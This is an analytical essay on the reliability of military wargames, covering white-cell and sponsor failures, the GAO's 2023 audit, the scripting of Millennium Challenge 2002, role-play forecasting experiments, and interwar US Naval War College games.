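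White cells fail mostly because of poor staffing. They have too few people, their members have second jobs, or nobody knows who decides what. Some members play Red and forget that they work for the white cell. Observers compete with players for telephones and computers, and a senior observer makes everyone more careful. Players are also more careful when they think about an outside audience, which is why most professional games promise not to attribute remarks. Weuve and colleagues say they have no easy answer when fear of an audience keeps a subject out of a game. Designers also cannot remove an institution's culture, such as the US Air Force's pride in controlling the air. They can only expect it to affect play and allow for it.

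Several of these faults push a game towards action. A scenario written to test military options may leave out the diplomacy that would normally come first, bored players want something to happen, and organisers skip the quiet weeks. A real government can wait for months, which is hard to do in a game that lasts only days. Players can resist this pressure, and some in RAND's political games became more cautious, but they had a month to play and nobody needed the game to produce a war by a set date.

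### Running out of time, and writing it up

Military games run for a fixed time, whether or not play is finished. When play falls behind, the director usually jumps ahead to the next phase, and the umpires have to assume all the decisions that the players would have made in between. Part of the game's story then comes from the umpires instead of the players, and Rubel had rarely, if ever, seen a report that admitted this. He argued that bad results are no better for being on schedule. He wanted institutions to let some games stop before they had met all their objectives, and to schedule later games that would start where those left off.

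Umpires also "hand-wave", assuming that a force has a capability nobody has demonstrated. They may have to in a game about future weapons. The remedy is to log each assumption so that analysts can discard any conclusion that depends on it. Analysts also need to know the players' reasons. Stephen Downes-Martin, one of the catalogue's compilers, estimated that 90% of a game's data is in the players' heads and is lost unless someone collects it immediately. Impatient sponsors make this harder by treating the first quick summary as the final analysis.

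The most common exaggeration about a wargame is that it "validated" a concept, which no single game can do. Weuve and colleagues say that games produce issues to investigate rather than lessons. Declaring a concept validated skips the analyst's job, which they describe as explaining why the players made their decisions and how those decisions led to the outcome.

### Pressure from above

Downes-Martin (2012), in *Your boss, players and sponsor*, blames many bad games on the three groups in its title, who all outrank the game director and try to redesign the game, often while it is running. Most are no longer experts in design, if they ever were, and some have a stake in the result. He once watched a retired three-star officer who was leading a team redesign a game during play. The director didn't dare to object, and the change seriously damaged the results for the game's sponsor, a serving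 four-star officer.

Downes-Martin's remedies start well before play. Instead of just inviting senior players, the director should explain the design to them, take any good suggestions, and turn down people who won't play the game as it stands. The director should also insist on about an hour with the sponsor in person. One sponsor contradicted his own staff about his first priority. Downes-Martin asks sponsors what they want, why they want it, why they don't already have it, and when they are leaving their post. The last question matters because officers change jobs every year or two, and a report that arrives after the sponsor has gone will probably influence nobody. If a boss demands changes during play, the director should explain the likely damage, say that the report will record the change and its source, and then obey if given a direct order.

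Much of this depends on the courage of someone whose career the boss controls. Downes-Martin recognises this and wants the director's organisation to be funded by someone other than the sponsor. A working group he later chaired asked how someone would design a game to deceive. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) notes that nearly all cases of scientific fraud share three conditions: people who think they know the answer, career pressure, and work that nobody expects to reproduce exactly. Wargaming has all three, which is a reason for precautions but not proof of fraud. The paper recommends that an independent board review each game from its objectives to its analysis, that Blue be able to lose, and that the sponsor be allowed to play Red but never Blue or umpire. A sponsor playing Red has some reason to look for holes in the plan.

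Their definition of validity is less helpful because it requires the sponsor to accept the game as valid. Taken literally, this requirement would let a sponsor invalidate a game with an unwelcome result by refusing to accept it.

### The 2023 audit

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the same pressures in the Defense Department's analytical wargames. For *Defense Analysis* (2023), GAO staff watched games and interviewed officials, research institutes and contractors, who agreed that all wargames are to some degree vulnerable to bias. Internal teams may want to spare their superiors embarrassment. Contractors have a financial reason to please the sponsor, and one military command suspected an aerospace company of using a game to promote systems it sold. The Naval War College and the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory said they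 could resist these pressures because their gaming staff are outside the sponsor's chain of command.

Officials also insisted that no single wargame should justify a major decision. The department's guidance could encourage sponsors to use one that way, since it describes wargames and experiments as providing "objective substantiation" and evidence for investment decisions. Comparing other games on the same subject could help restrain a sponsor who has a single favourable result, but GAO found that those games were hard to look up. Organisations kept their reports in separate systems and didn't have to upload them to the central repository, which several of the services' gaming officials had never heard of. Twenty years after Rubel's essay, no office was responsible for overseeing all of the department's wargames.

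GAO found enough good advice on wargaming to draw 13 common principles from ten sets of guidance already in use, but it also found a shortage of people and of access to classified data. The Naval War College could meet about 40% of the demand for its games, and eight of the 11 combatant commands, which run US operations around the world, said they lacked the resources for the games they needed. They turned to outside providers, who often couldn't see the classified data. One research institute didn't know about certain underwater capabilities, so it couldn't rule properly on players' moves.

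The department agreed with all ten of GAO's recommendations but had carried out only three by December 2025, according to GAO. The Navy, Air Force and Space Force have set education or qualification standards for their wargamers, and the Naval War College has added a two-week introductory course. These steps should reduce the number of untrained umpires and analysts. The seven recommendations still open include those on shared data, a common calendar and the risks of using outside providers. The department has reported no progress on the problems that let a sponsor seek out a game that will give the result it wants, or hide a result it dislikes. The 2004 catalogue is still relevant enough that CNA reprinted it in December 2024.

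### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-documented bad wargame is Millennium Challenge, which US Joint Forces Command ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002. The command developed ways for the armed services to fight together, and Congress had ordered the exercise. According to the fullest account, Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015), more than 13,500 people took part at 17 simulation sites and nine live training sites, and the exercise cost about $250 million.

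The command wanted to test "rapid decisive operations", the idea that better information and networks would let US forces win quickly. To support this, analysts would produce an "operational net assessment", a study of the enemy's politics, economy and forces as one system. Commanders would then use "effects-based operations", choosing whatever action, military or not, would have the most useful effect on that system.

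The scenario was set in the Persian Gulf in 2007. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led a Blue team of 350 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded a Red team of 90, which most people took to represent Iraq or Iran. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, picked Van Riper because he was "devious", and announced before the start that Red could win. Van Riper had some reason to doubt this, because in the previous year's exercise the white cell had ruled that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue had never found them. The command had then told Congress that the earlier exercise supported its ideas.

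#### The attack

Blue began with an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper tried twice to open talks, watched more ships enter the Gulf, and decided to strike first. His forces fired missiles from the shore, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft while speedboats full of explosives attacked the fleet. According to Zenko, they sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier. Van Riper said it took five minutes, "maybe ten".

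Van Riper described his preparations in a secret report to the command, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The Pentagon released part of it in 2024, eleven years after a researcher requested it (National Security Archive, 2024). According to the report, Red sent its most sensitive messages by courier and used lights to signal to aircraft, so Blue had little to intercept. The day before the attack, Red rehearsed it over land with about two-thirds of the planned number of aircraft, and Blue didn't react. On 15 July Blue's own analysts had noted that Red seemed to be practising simultaneous missile strikes from sea and air on a valuable US ship. Blue therefore had the information, but the theory being tested depended on commanders understanding what they knew and acting on it in time.

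The white cell then brought most of the fleet back, much as Japanese umpires had done in a game before the Battle of Midway in 1942. It ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper wrote that the white cell had based the number on the fewest losses that would let Blue continue.

#### Was it the computer's fault?

The organisers had linked 42 of the services' computer models. They discovered afterwards that the way the models interacted had prevented some of Blue's defensive missiles from shooting down missiles fired from aircraft. This flaw, which Van Riper reported himself, is a serious argument against treating the sinking as a finding. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare had assessed the damage separately. He later removed every hit by an air-launched missile, which favours Blue because it assumes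 that the fleet would have stopped them all. Only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, came off the list of losses.

On this evidence the fault explains very little of Red's success, but the evidence is one expert's judgement, reported by Red's commander, and parts of the passage remain secret. "Sunk" may also be too strong, since the report lists many ships as "out of action", separately from those "destroyed". Other errors helped Blue. By Van Riper's count, Blue fired 67 more anti-missile interceptors than would have existed even if the first 50 had arrived a year early.

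#### Why the organisers intervened

Kernan said in his defence that he had real troops waiting. Paratroopers and marines had left their normal training to practise a forced landing. They had a window of only 36 hours, and they couldn't land if Blue had no fleet. "I had to do the forcible entry piece," he told Zenko. At a press conference that September (Kernan and Cash, 2002, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*), he added that the services needed some of the equipment for operations after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that no exercise can leave the opposing force unconstrained.

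This is a good reason to restore the ships. A white cell might do the same in any training game, and it deceives nobody if the report records the first result. But the landing doesn't explain everything that followed. On 29 July the exercise director began giving orders to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper, who gave up command and stayed as an adviser. The white cell forbade Red to fire on the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. It also told Red's air-defence crews to switch on their radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and its messages show that it planned to turn off any that survived.

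That much might have helped the landing. But a week later, Blue couldn't gather enough strength to take four islands, so the white cell had Red surrender two of them. Blue also failed to locate Red's commander, the character Van Riper had played, though superior information was supposed to make that possible. From 5 August the white cell scripted his position each day until Blue killed him, as planned, on the 9th.

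The white cell also refused to let Red use chemical weapons. It said first that this would be out of character, and later that Blue's response would involve secrets above the exercise's classification. Van Riper said his character's profile clearly allowed it.

The game was also biased towards action over diplomacy, since a peaceful settlement would have disrupted the schedule, just as losing the fleet would have. Blue rejected every offer of talks or a ceasefire. Van Riper accepted that negotiations couldn't have been allowed to succeed "for exercise purposes", because troops were waiting to land, but he thought Blue should at least have pretended to negotiate in order to hide its plans.

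#### Two reports

Van Riper signed his report on 12 August, three days before the exercise ended. He concluded that Blue had won by script, that the result had been fixed since at least 31 July, and that the command could present the event only as a training exercise. The command's 752-page report, which was not public for years, supports his main charge. In a passage that Zenko quotes, the command wrote that Red's freedom was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted". It also acknowledged that changes to the rules might have given Blue an advantage, and it attributed Blue's apparent success mainly to larger and better forces, which makes the exercise weak evidence for the value of better information.

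U.S. Joint Forces Command and Van Riper disagreed about what anyone could still learn from the event. In the same report, the command calls it "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". Van Riper didn't see how a scripted event could assess a concept.

He distrusted the concepts before he started, and Zenko thinks he set out to show their faults, so he wasn't a neutral witness. He could also see only Red's side. He complained that Blue made almost no effort to influence Red's people and leaders, but the white cell's staff later told him that Blue had made many such efforts, none of which had reached him. In his favour, he graded each limitation by importance, marking several as minor, and the command admitted the most damaging one.

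He also corrects Zenko's claim that neither side could attack at night. The white cell's messages, which Van Riper copied into his report, show that under the rules of 29 July Red's land forces couldn't start a fight after dark but Blue's could.

#### What did the organisers claim to have validated?

Accounts differ on how many concepts officials declared validated. Zenko reports that it was all 11 major concepts. Anderson, who had been on the Red team, and Dilegge recall in *Six Rules for Wargaming* (2015) that the deputy commander said it was three. By September, Kernan was putting forward only two of his four main concepts, a permanent headquarters staff and a group to coordinate with civilian agencies. He said that effects-based operations and the net assessment needed more work.

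Kernan's choice was more defensible than the first announcements, for a reason Rubel gives in his essay. Most of a wargame is simulation, but officers who use a network to command one another in a game really are commanding one another, so bad rulings about the battle may do less damage to what analysts learn about the staff. Kernan could point to an army corps that took over as Blue's headquarters at less than two weeks' notice, after the original one went to Afghanistan, and was working within days. That is evidence about how a headquarters performs, even if Red was following a script. The two ideas he held back depended most on how an enemy would react.

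Bell, whose fleet it was, learned from the sinking. He called it a "watershed" and, by his own estimate, set up at least 20 red teams in later commands. But Zenko found that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and his senior officials were unable or unwilling to hear the bad news. The researcher who obtained Van Riper's report thinks its findings foreshadowed the difficulties of the Iraq war. The fit is loose, because Red's great success was an attack on a fleet, while US forces in Iraq took Baghdad within weeks in 2003 and had their worst troubles afterwards.

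### Matching the events to the catalogue

Nearly every element of the game failed in some way.

| Element | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | One event had to test new ideas and exercise live troops | Run separate events |
| Scenario | Play began with Blue's fleet already in the Gulf, skipping 17 days in which Red had planned to attack it | Start earlier, or draw no conclusions about reaching the Gulf |
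| Database | Blue had weapons that didn't yet exist, in impossible numbers | Hold both sides to the same standard of proof |
| Models | Linked programs disabled some of Blue's defences | Test the links before play |
| Rules | The rules for night fighting changed twice in two days | Fix the rules and share them |
| Infrastructure | Red couldn't shoot down a transport aircraft because the computer tracking Blue's deployment was short of memory | Record the refusal and its effect |
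| Players | Red's commander lost control of his own side | Let Red play, or say that it isn't playing |
| White cell | It gave Red's staff conflicting orders and scripted its defeats | Log every intervention |
| Analysis | Officials announced validation within weeks | Wait, and use independent analysts |
| Culture and audience | Rumsfeld had endorsed the exercise in person | Put the analysts beyond the sponsor's reach |

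Most of these failures follow from the first one. The landing had to happen and Blue needed a fleet for it, so Red couldn't keep its victory. The first of Anderson and Dilegge's six rules is never to combine a wargame, an experiment and a real-world exercise.

The failures of analysis had a different cause. Anderson and Dilegge say that the staff who had developed the concepts supervised Blue, Red and the white cell, and then analysed the results. Independent analysts had recommended scrapping the concepts after smaller trials, and the command responded by replacing those analysts with its own people. The Defense Science Board, which advises the defense secretary, later provided an outside review, but its *Phase I Report of the DSB Task Force on Joint Experimentation* (2003) based its observations about the exercise on brief presentations. The board wrote that even when the concept under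 test turns out badly, an experiment fails "only if nothing is learned".

Rubel's advice about unfinished games suggests a way Kernan could have kept his landing and learned more from the sinking. The white cell could have ended the first game when the fleet went down, recorded a Red victory, and started a second game the next morning with the ships afloat and the troops ready. Joint Forces Command would then have had to report one loss and one training exercise instead of a victory.

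## Can a game forecast what opponents will decide?

Robert Rubel, whose essay led to the 2004 catalogue of failures, argues in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) that games must have some predictive value, although wargamers commonly say they have none. He reasons that people play games to make better decisions later, and a game's lessons can improve those decisions only if the real world behaves somewhat as the game did. But he denies that a game can forecast how a war will go, because thousands of accidents that no commander controls also affect the result. At best, a game indicates what might happen and what might cause it.

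Some lessons from games are much firmer than lessons about what an opponent will do. In one homeland security game, officials of a state emergency agency learned that they had to ask formally for federal help in a disaster and couldn't just expect it to arrive. That was true outside the game, whether or not the scenario was realistic. A lesson about an opponent's decisions depends on whether the Red players chose as the real opponent would, and often on the umpires too. Rubel thinks a game in which umpires rule freely can expose a flaw in a plan but can't show who would win.

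Rubel offers reasoning rather than measurements. Three decades earlier, Brewer (1974) noted in *Gaming* that many fundamental questions about using games to forecast were unanswered, including how to validate the games. Validation here means comparing players' decisions with those of the real parties, which two researchers have done for a series of conflicts.

### Role-players, game theorists and guesswork

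*Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) describes role-plays of real conflicts that Armstrong had been running at the Wharton School since the 1970s. The method, called simulated interaction, needs no umpire. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) reused four of Armstrong's conflicts, added two more, and tested whether game theorists could predict the decisions as well as role-players could.

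The researchers changed names and other details of the conflicts, but kept the substance, so that participants wouldn't recognise them and remember how they ended. For a nurses' pay dispute, Green used the real names until one participant objected to playing a real person. Role-players read about their own part before they read about the conflict. Then they met and bargained until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within about an hour. They picked the option on a printed list that matched their decision or, if they had run out of time, the one they thought they would have reached.

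Nearly all the players were students. Seventeen groups of ten played out a dispute over a steel company's investments, and 22 groups of five played out the nurses' dispute. Each group of five had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator, whose help the two sides had to accept if they hadn't agreed within 30 minutes.

Other students read about the conflicts and picked the decision they thought most likely, without acting them out. Green also emailed 558 people, most of them members of the Game Theory Society, and 21 game theorists replied with forecasts. They had a median of about six years' experience, spent nearly 40 minutes on each conflict on average, and knew that Green would publish their names. Each list had three to six decisions, so random guessing would have been right about 28% of the time.

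In the five conflicts where the opposing parties interacted, the students who guessed were right 27% of the time, the game theorists 28% and the role-players 61%. Commentators suggested that game theorists might do better with other kinds of conflict. Green (2005, *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*) therefore added three conflicts of types that game theorists had already tried to predict: a corporate takeover, an argument over one employee's pay grade, and a dispute over river water. On these, the game theorists were right 39% of the time and the role-players 63%. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for all eight conflicts.

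| Conflict | Chance | Students guessing | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum to demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand 55% of clubs' revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Philco proposes selling appliances through a supermarket chain | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Alltel tries to take over a smaller telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
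| British Steel's managers disagree about buying new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee disputes the pay grade for her job | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria approach war over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and managers dispute a pay offer | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

(The working paper, Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, put the guessing students at 32%.)

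The role-players beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by chance one time in 256. Pooling the runs helped further, with the role-players' most common decision matching the real one in seven conflicts and the game theorists' most common forecast in three. Green also had five people rate how useful each wrong answer would have been on a ten-point scale, since a forecast of one new steel plant is better than a forecast of none when the company buys two. The role-players averaged 6.6, the game theorists 4.3 and random choice 4.1.

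Few people expected this result. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 people, including academics, police educators and conflict managers, to guess how accurate each method would be. The median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for student role-players. Game theorists with more experience did no better than those with less. Those with less than five years' experience were right 38% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest.

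### Playing a role or imagining it

Armstrong tested whether the role-players did better just because they had been told to see the conflict from one party's side. He gave role descriptions to 48 pairs of people and asked them to discuss the artists' protest or the supermarket deal from the parties' points of view, then predict the result. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of people who had received no role information.

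Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, repeated the test on a larger scale. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year university students to forecast decisions in nine conflicts by thinking about how each party would see the situation. The experts were right 31% of the time and the second-year students 33%, compared with 28% expected by chance. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

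This suggests that a red cell should play against people representing Blue, with each side responding to the other, rather than only write papers about what the adversary will do. But the experiment didn't test the main advantage a red cell is supposed to have, years of knowledge about a particular government. The disguises that kept participants from remembering the outcome also kept them from using what they knew about the real parties. An Iraq specialist reading about two invented countries, for example, would lose most of the benefit of that expertise.

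Experts did better when they had a procedure for using what they knew. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to list similar past conflicts, rate how similar each one was, and match each conflict's outcome to one of the possible decisions. An administrator then derived the forecasts, which were right 46% of the time, against 32% for experts without the procedure. Experts who could think of at least two analogies, and had direct experience of the closest one, were right 60% of the time, about as accurate as the role-players. For a race to develop a new technology, though, it may be hard to find anyone with direct experience of a close analogy.

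### How far to trust the result

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Green and Armstrong, who both favour the method. In an article for Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, Armstrong wrote that he had worked in forecasting since 1960 and had never seen another method produce such large improvements. He expected reviewers to reject the surprising findings in Green's first paper, so, with the editor's permission, he promised Green that it would be accepted if Green responded reasonably to any substantive concerns. Armstrong (2002) disclosed this in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, a commentary in the same issue as the paper, but the arrangement made the outside check weaker than usual.

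In *Embroiled in a conflict*, a reply to the commentators, Green (2002) invited advocates of game theory to replicate the study. Three years later, he had found no comparisons of the methods other than his own and Armstrong's. Later tests of analogies and role thinking also came from Green and Armstrong, and no independent team appears to have repeated the experiments.

Armstrong's commentary is also why the comparison usually covers five conflicts instead of six. In the sixth, students played the directors of a drug company deciding whether to withdraw Panalba, a product that government regulators wanted off the market. Nobody played the regulators or the patients, so Armstrong left it out because the parties didn't interact. His reason was sound, and he had written the year before that role-playing works best when two parties interact. But Panalba was also the only conflict in which the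 game theorists did better than the role-players, by 84% to 76%. Across all six conflicts, the role-players scored 64% and the game theorists 37%, and leaving out Panalba widened that gap from 27 points to 33.

A bigger concern is that researchers may have picked conflicts with surprising endings, which would make ordinary judgement look bad, as Armstrong admitted in 2001. To check for this bias, his commentary compared conflicts that were easy to guess with ones that were hard, and found that role-playing cut errors by about half in both groups. This suggests that the benefit didn't depend on how hard the chosen conflicts were to guess, but it can't show how well the method would work on conflicts that nobody thought interesting enough to write up.

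A few of the endings in the table may have been unusually surprising. In the artists' protest, the football dispute and the supermarket deal, students who guessed did much worse than chance, which is hard to do unless the real decision looks unlikely. All three cases came from Armstrong's earlier work. Without them, the role-players' average lead over the guessing students falls from 31 points to 23, which is still large, and the role-players were ahead in each of the remaining five cases.

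Armstrong argued that other features of the design favoured the game theorists. They had volunteered, had professional reputations to protect and presumably wanted game theory to do well, whereas many of the role-players were students who happened to be in a class. But Green found no sign that the game theorists had built formal models. The experiments therefore show that game theorists' informal forecasts were poor, but not whether a properly worked-out model would have done better.

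The printed lists also made forecasting easier than it is in practice. For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers wrote the list after the conflict was over, so they could make sure it included the real decision. Even so, when Green's five raters compared the options with what had actually happened, a majority thought that none of the options for the nurses, the pay grade or the Euphrates fitted completely. A planner has to write the list before the opponent decides, and the opponent may do something that isn't on it.

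The football dispute was a fairer test because Armstrong's group ran the role-play from news reports published before negotiations had begun. The role-players went on strike in 60% of the forecasts. Armstrong's prediction of a strike appeared in the *Philadelphia Inquirer* on 8 July 1982, well before the players walked out. An insurance company was then selling strike cover based on a much lower estimate of the risk.

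### From a pay dispute to a technology race

Only one of the eight conflicts was between countries. In 1975 Syria was filling a reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, Iraq was running short of water, and both had troops on the border. The players had to decide whether Iraq would declare war, Iraq would bomb the dam, or Syria would release more water. Role-players were right nine times out of ten and game theorists in six forecasts out of eight, but there were too few forecasts to show whether one method was more accurate. The conflict most like those strategists care about therefore gives the weakest evidence that role-playing is the better method.

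Unlike these conflicts, a technology race usually involves more than two parties, because companies and allied governments make their own decisions. Armstrong thinks role-playing works best with two parties, because the mix of interests is hard to reproduce when there are many. His example is a mock convention at which students of Washington and Lee University play the politicians and interest groups choosing a presidential candidate. From 1908 to 1984, it picked the right candidate 13 times out of 18. But in the 12 contests that also had opinion polls, the convention was right eight times, the same as the polls.

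A race also consists of many decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Suppose its course depends on five decisions, and role-players forecast each one correctly 62% of the time if they got the earlier ones right. They would forecast the whole sequence correctly 9% of the time (0.62⁵). If the organisers pooled many runs at each step and were right seven times in eight, as Green was, they would forecast the whole sequence correctly 51% of the time. Both calculations assume that the method works as well on the fifth decision as on the first, even though the players would by then be working from a partly invented situation.

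The outcome of a technology race depends partly on things nobody decides, such as whether a rival's engineers can solve a manufacturing problem. Players can show how a government might respond if the engineers succeeded, but not whether they will. The organisers have to supply that answer, and everything that follows in the game depends on it.

They may also have to simplify the politics to get through several years in a day or two. Rubel watched this distort a US Naval War College game in 2000. The game was about how quickly commanders could act, so its directors pressed the small group playing the national leadership to decide fast and aggressively. Commanders then struck first and won easily, and the official report praised speed of command. Rubel thought the leadership had behaved too unrealistically for the game to support that conclusion.

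Green's introduction gives an example somewhat closer to a race. In 1999, as New Zealand's government was splitting up its state electricity generator, a private competitor, Contact Energy, asked its executives to play the managers of the rival companies in the new market. They acted so differently in these roles from how they believed the competitors would act that the company ignored the result. A general manager told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost." This is one manager's recollection, and companies whose role-plays turned out wrong have less reason to talk about them.

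The experiments better support using games to forecast one decision at a time. The organisers of the export-ban game could pick a decision, such as whether the first ally joins, and have ten separate groups play the negotiation from the same page or so of facts, which is close to what Armstrong and Green tested. Once the ally has decided in real life, the organisers could update the page and run the next negotiation. They might then be less surprised by the next move, though they would learn little about where the race will be in five years.

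### What a number of runs can show

Armstrong treats the share of role-plays that end in a given decision as the probability of that decision. If four out of five role-plays led to a strike, he would forecast an 80% chance of a strike. Five role-plays are too few to support such a precise figure, because the standard 95% confidence interval for that result extends from about 28% to more than 99%.

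People often draw a stronger conclusion when something never happens. Suppose that none of six runs of a game ends in a treaty. If *p* is the chance of a treaty in any one run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest value of *p* that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this equal to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

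| Runs, none ending in a treaty | Highest chance of a treaty still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 43 | 6.7% |

After six runs without a treaty, the true chance of one could still be as high as 39%, though six runs don't show that 39% is likely. If all six runs end in a treaty, the true chance could be as low as 61%. The organisers would need 59 runs without a treaty to bring the upper limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%, but Rubel notes that most wargames are played once.

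These limits concern how often a treaty would happen in the game. No number of runs can show whether it would happen as often in the world. Researchers would have to compare the frequencies in many games with real events, and eight conflicts are far too few to show whether outcomes that occur in 80% of runs also occur 80% of the time in reality.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that once the true chance is known, the result of one run doesn't help predict another. Runs of the same game rarely meet this condition. In an extreme case, half of all white cells might never allow a treaty, because they think no government would trust the other side, while the other half run games in which a treaty happens 40% of the time. The chance of a treaty across all white cells would then be 20%. If a different white cell, chosen at random, ran each of 43 games, the chance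 of never seeing a treaty would be less than one in 10,000. If one randomly chosen white cell ran all 43, the chance would be 50%, because half of white cells never allow a treaty. An analyst would learn a lot about that white cell from the 43 runs, but hardly anything about treaties.

A shared scenario has a similar effect. If every run starts with Red a year behind and deeply suspicious of Blue, any mistake in those assumptions biases all the results in the same direction. A shared pool of players has this effect too. Players from the same few institutes tend to have read the same articles and hold similar views of Red, and those who have played before may remember what worked. More runs will average out the luck of the dice, but they won't correct a mistake that all the runs share.

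Armstrong and Green's own data have a mild form of this problem. Armstrong had each side in a role-play report the decision separately and counted two forecasts per meeting, though he warned that the two would be highly correlated. According to Knowledge at Wharton, 352 students played the first five conflicts, and 280 of them played the steel or nurses' disputes. That leaves 72 people for the 36 forecasts about the artists, the football players and the supermarket. Since four people took part in each meeting, those forecasts seem to have come from 18 meetings. The 60% figure for the football strike would then be based on five meetings.

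Rubel had seen a military organisation make a much worse version of the mistake. It collected findings from many games and gave more weight to those that came up more often. But the findings were mostly comments by senior experts, and the same experts attended game after game, so the organisation counted one person's opinion several times. He also warns against counting events across games with different purposes. A type of ship might be sunk in two games, once because it was vulnerable and once because the umpires wanted to see how headquarters handled the news. He recommends piecing together what can be learned about a problem from different games and ignoring how often each thing happened.

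That advice suits games that were never meant to be compared. When designers keep a game simple and plan from the start to repeat it, Rubel accepts that the results can be valid statistical data. For role-plays, Armstrong suggests about ten sessions, with half the groups using one description of the conflict and half using another that a colleague wrote independently. Some players should act as they would in the role, and others as they think the real person would. If the answers differ much, the organisers should trust the forecast less and run more sessions. Green estimated that writing the description and running ten role-plays would cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, which is inexpensive by the standards of wargaming.

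## Which past games proved right, and who listened?

Green and Armstrong could score their role-plays because each ended in a choice from a short list. A large wargame produces hundreds of moves and opinions, and later events usually match some of them and contradict others. It is often easier to find out whether anyone acted on a game, since a change to a war plan or a ship design leaves records.

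### Aircraft carriers at Newport

The strongest case on technology comes from the US Naval War College, which taught mainly through wargames between the world wars. The naval historian Norman Friedman writes in a Hoover Institution essay that each year's games ended with a month-long "Big Game", which usually played out all or part of the plan for a war with Japan. Students commanded both fleets, and either side could ruin the other's plan. Jon Scott Logel of the college's wargaming department says in *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), a Hoover Institution discussion among historians, that umpires in the 1930s could spend 57 minutes working out three minutes of battle.

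The US Navy had no aircraft carrier in service in February 1921, when Admiral William Sims, president of the Naval War College, told a congressional committee that a carrier might become "a capital ship more powerful than the battleship". Horwood and Price (2021), in *'A Fundamental Weapon'*, describe his plan to test the idea by having half the students command a fleet with more carriers and the other half a fleet of battleships. Sims had already made up his mind about carriers, and he was willing to change a game's figures to support his views. To show that the Washington naval treaty was a bad deal for the United States, he gave British ships much more powerful guns than they really had. With the correct figures, Friedman says, the American fleet did rather better.

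Players learned that carriers could do great damage but were easily damaged, so they should sail apart from the battleships. They also learned how much depended on finding the enemy first. In a game played soon after 1933, the American fleet slipped away by a northern route, and the Japanese commander spent at least three weeks looking for it. The Navy could hardly have learned this from a live exercise, because sending a fleet to sea costs too much to let it sail for weeks without meeting an opponent.

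Some of these lessons reached the Navy as official advice. In 1924 Captain Harris Laning testified about the carriers' performance in the games before the General Board, the officers who advised on what ships to build. When the Navy later asked how it should use carriers, the college's president replied with percentages from the 1930 games, and Friedman says the answer shaped the next class of carriers. College staff also umpired the Fleet Problems, the Navy's annual exercises at sea, so they could compare the games with real ships and aircraft.

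The games also influenced the Navy through the students. Raymond Spruance, a specialist in cruisers, learned enough about aircraft at Newport to command carriers at the Battle of Midway. William Halsey arrived as a destroyer specialist and left wanting to train in aviation. Ernest King, who commanded the whole Navy in the war, took part in the 1933 game and argued that year for separating the carriers from the main fleet.

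The college's statistics could also mislead. The college advised against putting torpedoes on heavy cruisers because, in its games, most of the torpedoes were still on board when the ship sank. Other navies kept torpedoes on their cruisers. From 1936 Japan had a torpedo, later nicknamed the Long Lance, with a range of about 20 kilometres, roughly the same as a cruiser's guns, and American cruisers suffered badly from it.

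Historians dispute how much the games contributed to victory in the Pacific. In *Winning a Future War*, Friedman (2018) argues that their contribution was enormous and perhaps decisive. He contrasts this with Britain, where naval college students in the 1930s heard one lecture on naval aviation and played one game, and where the Royal Navy had an undistinguished record with aircraft. But Britain had handed its naval aircraft to the new Royal Air Force in 1918, which by itself could explain much of the difference. According to a survey in *Military Strategy Magazine*, earlier historians of the American carriers attributed the carriers' success mainly to shipbuilding and better aircraft.

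### The game that changed a war plan

Until 1933 the U.S. Navy planned to answer a Japanese attack on the Philippines by steaming straight across the Pacific to relieve Manila, a plan officers called the "through ticket". In that year's Big Game, Blue, the American side, carried out the plan and won its battle. Captain Van Auken, who evaluated the games, found that most of the American battleships had been holed below the waterline and would stay afloat only while their pumps ran. Manila had fallen before they could arrive, and the anchorages in the southern Philippines had no dry docks, so the battleships would sink at anchor while the Japanese could go home for repairs.

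Van Auken's report went to the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer, who replaced the through ticket with a step-by-step advance from island to island, which is how the United States fought the war from 1943. The report was more persuasive than an ordinary after-action report because Van Auken's staff had laid out the routes, forces and losses from all six Big Games since 1928 on one large sheet, though American officers had played Japan in every game.

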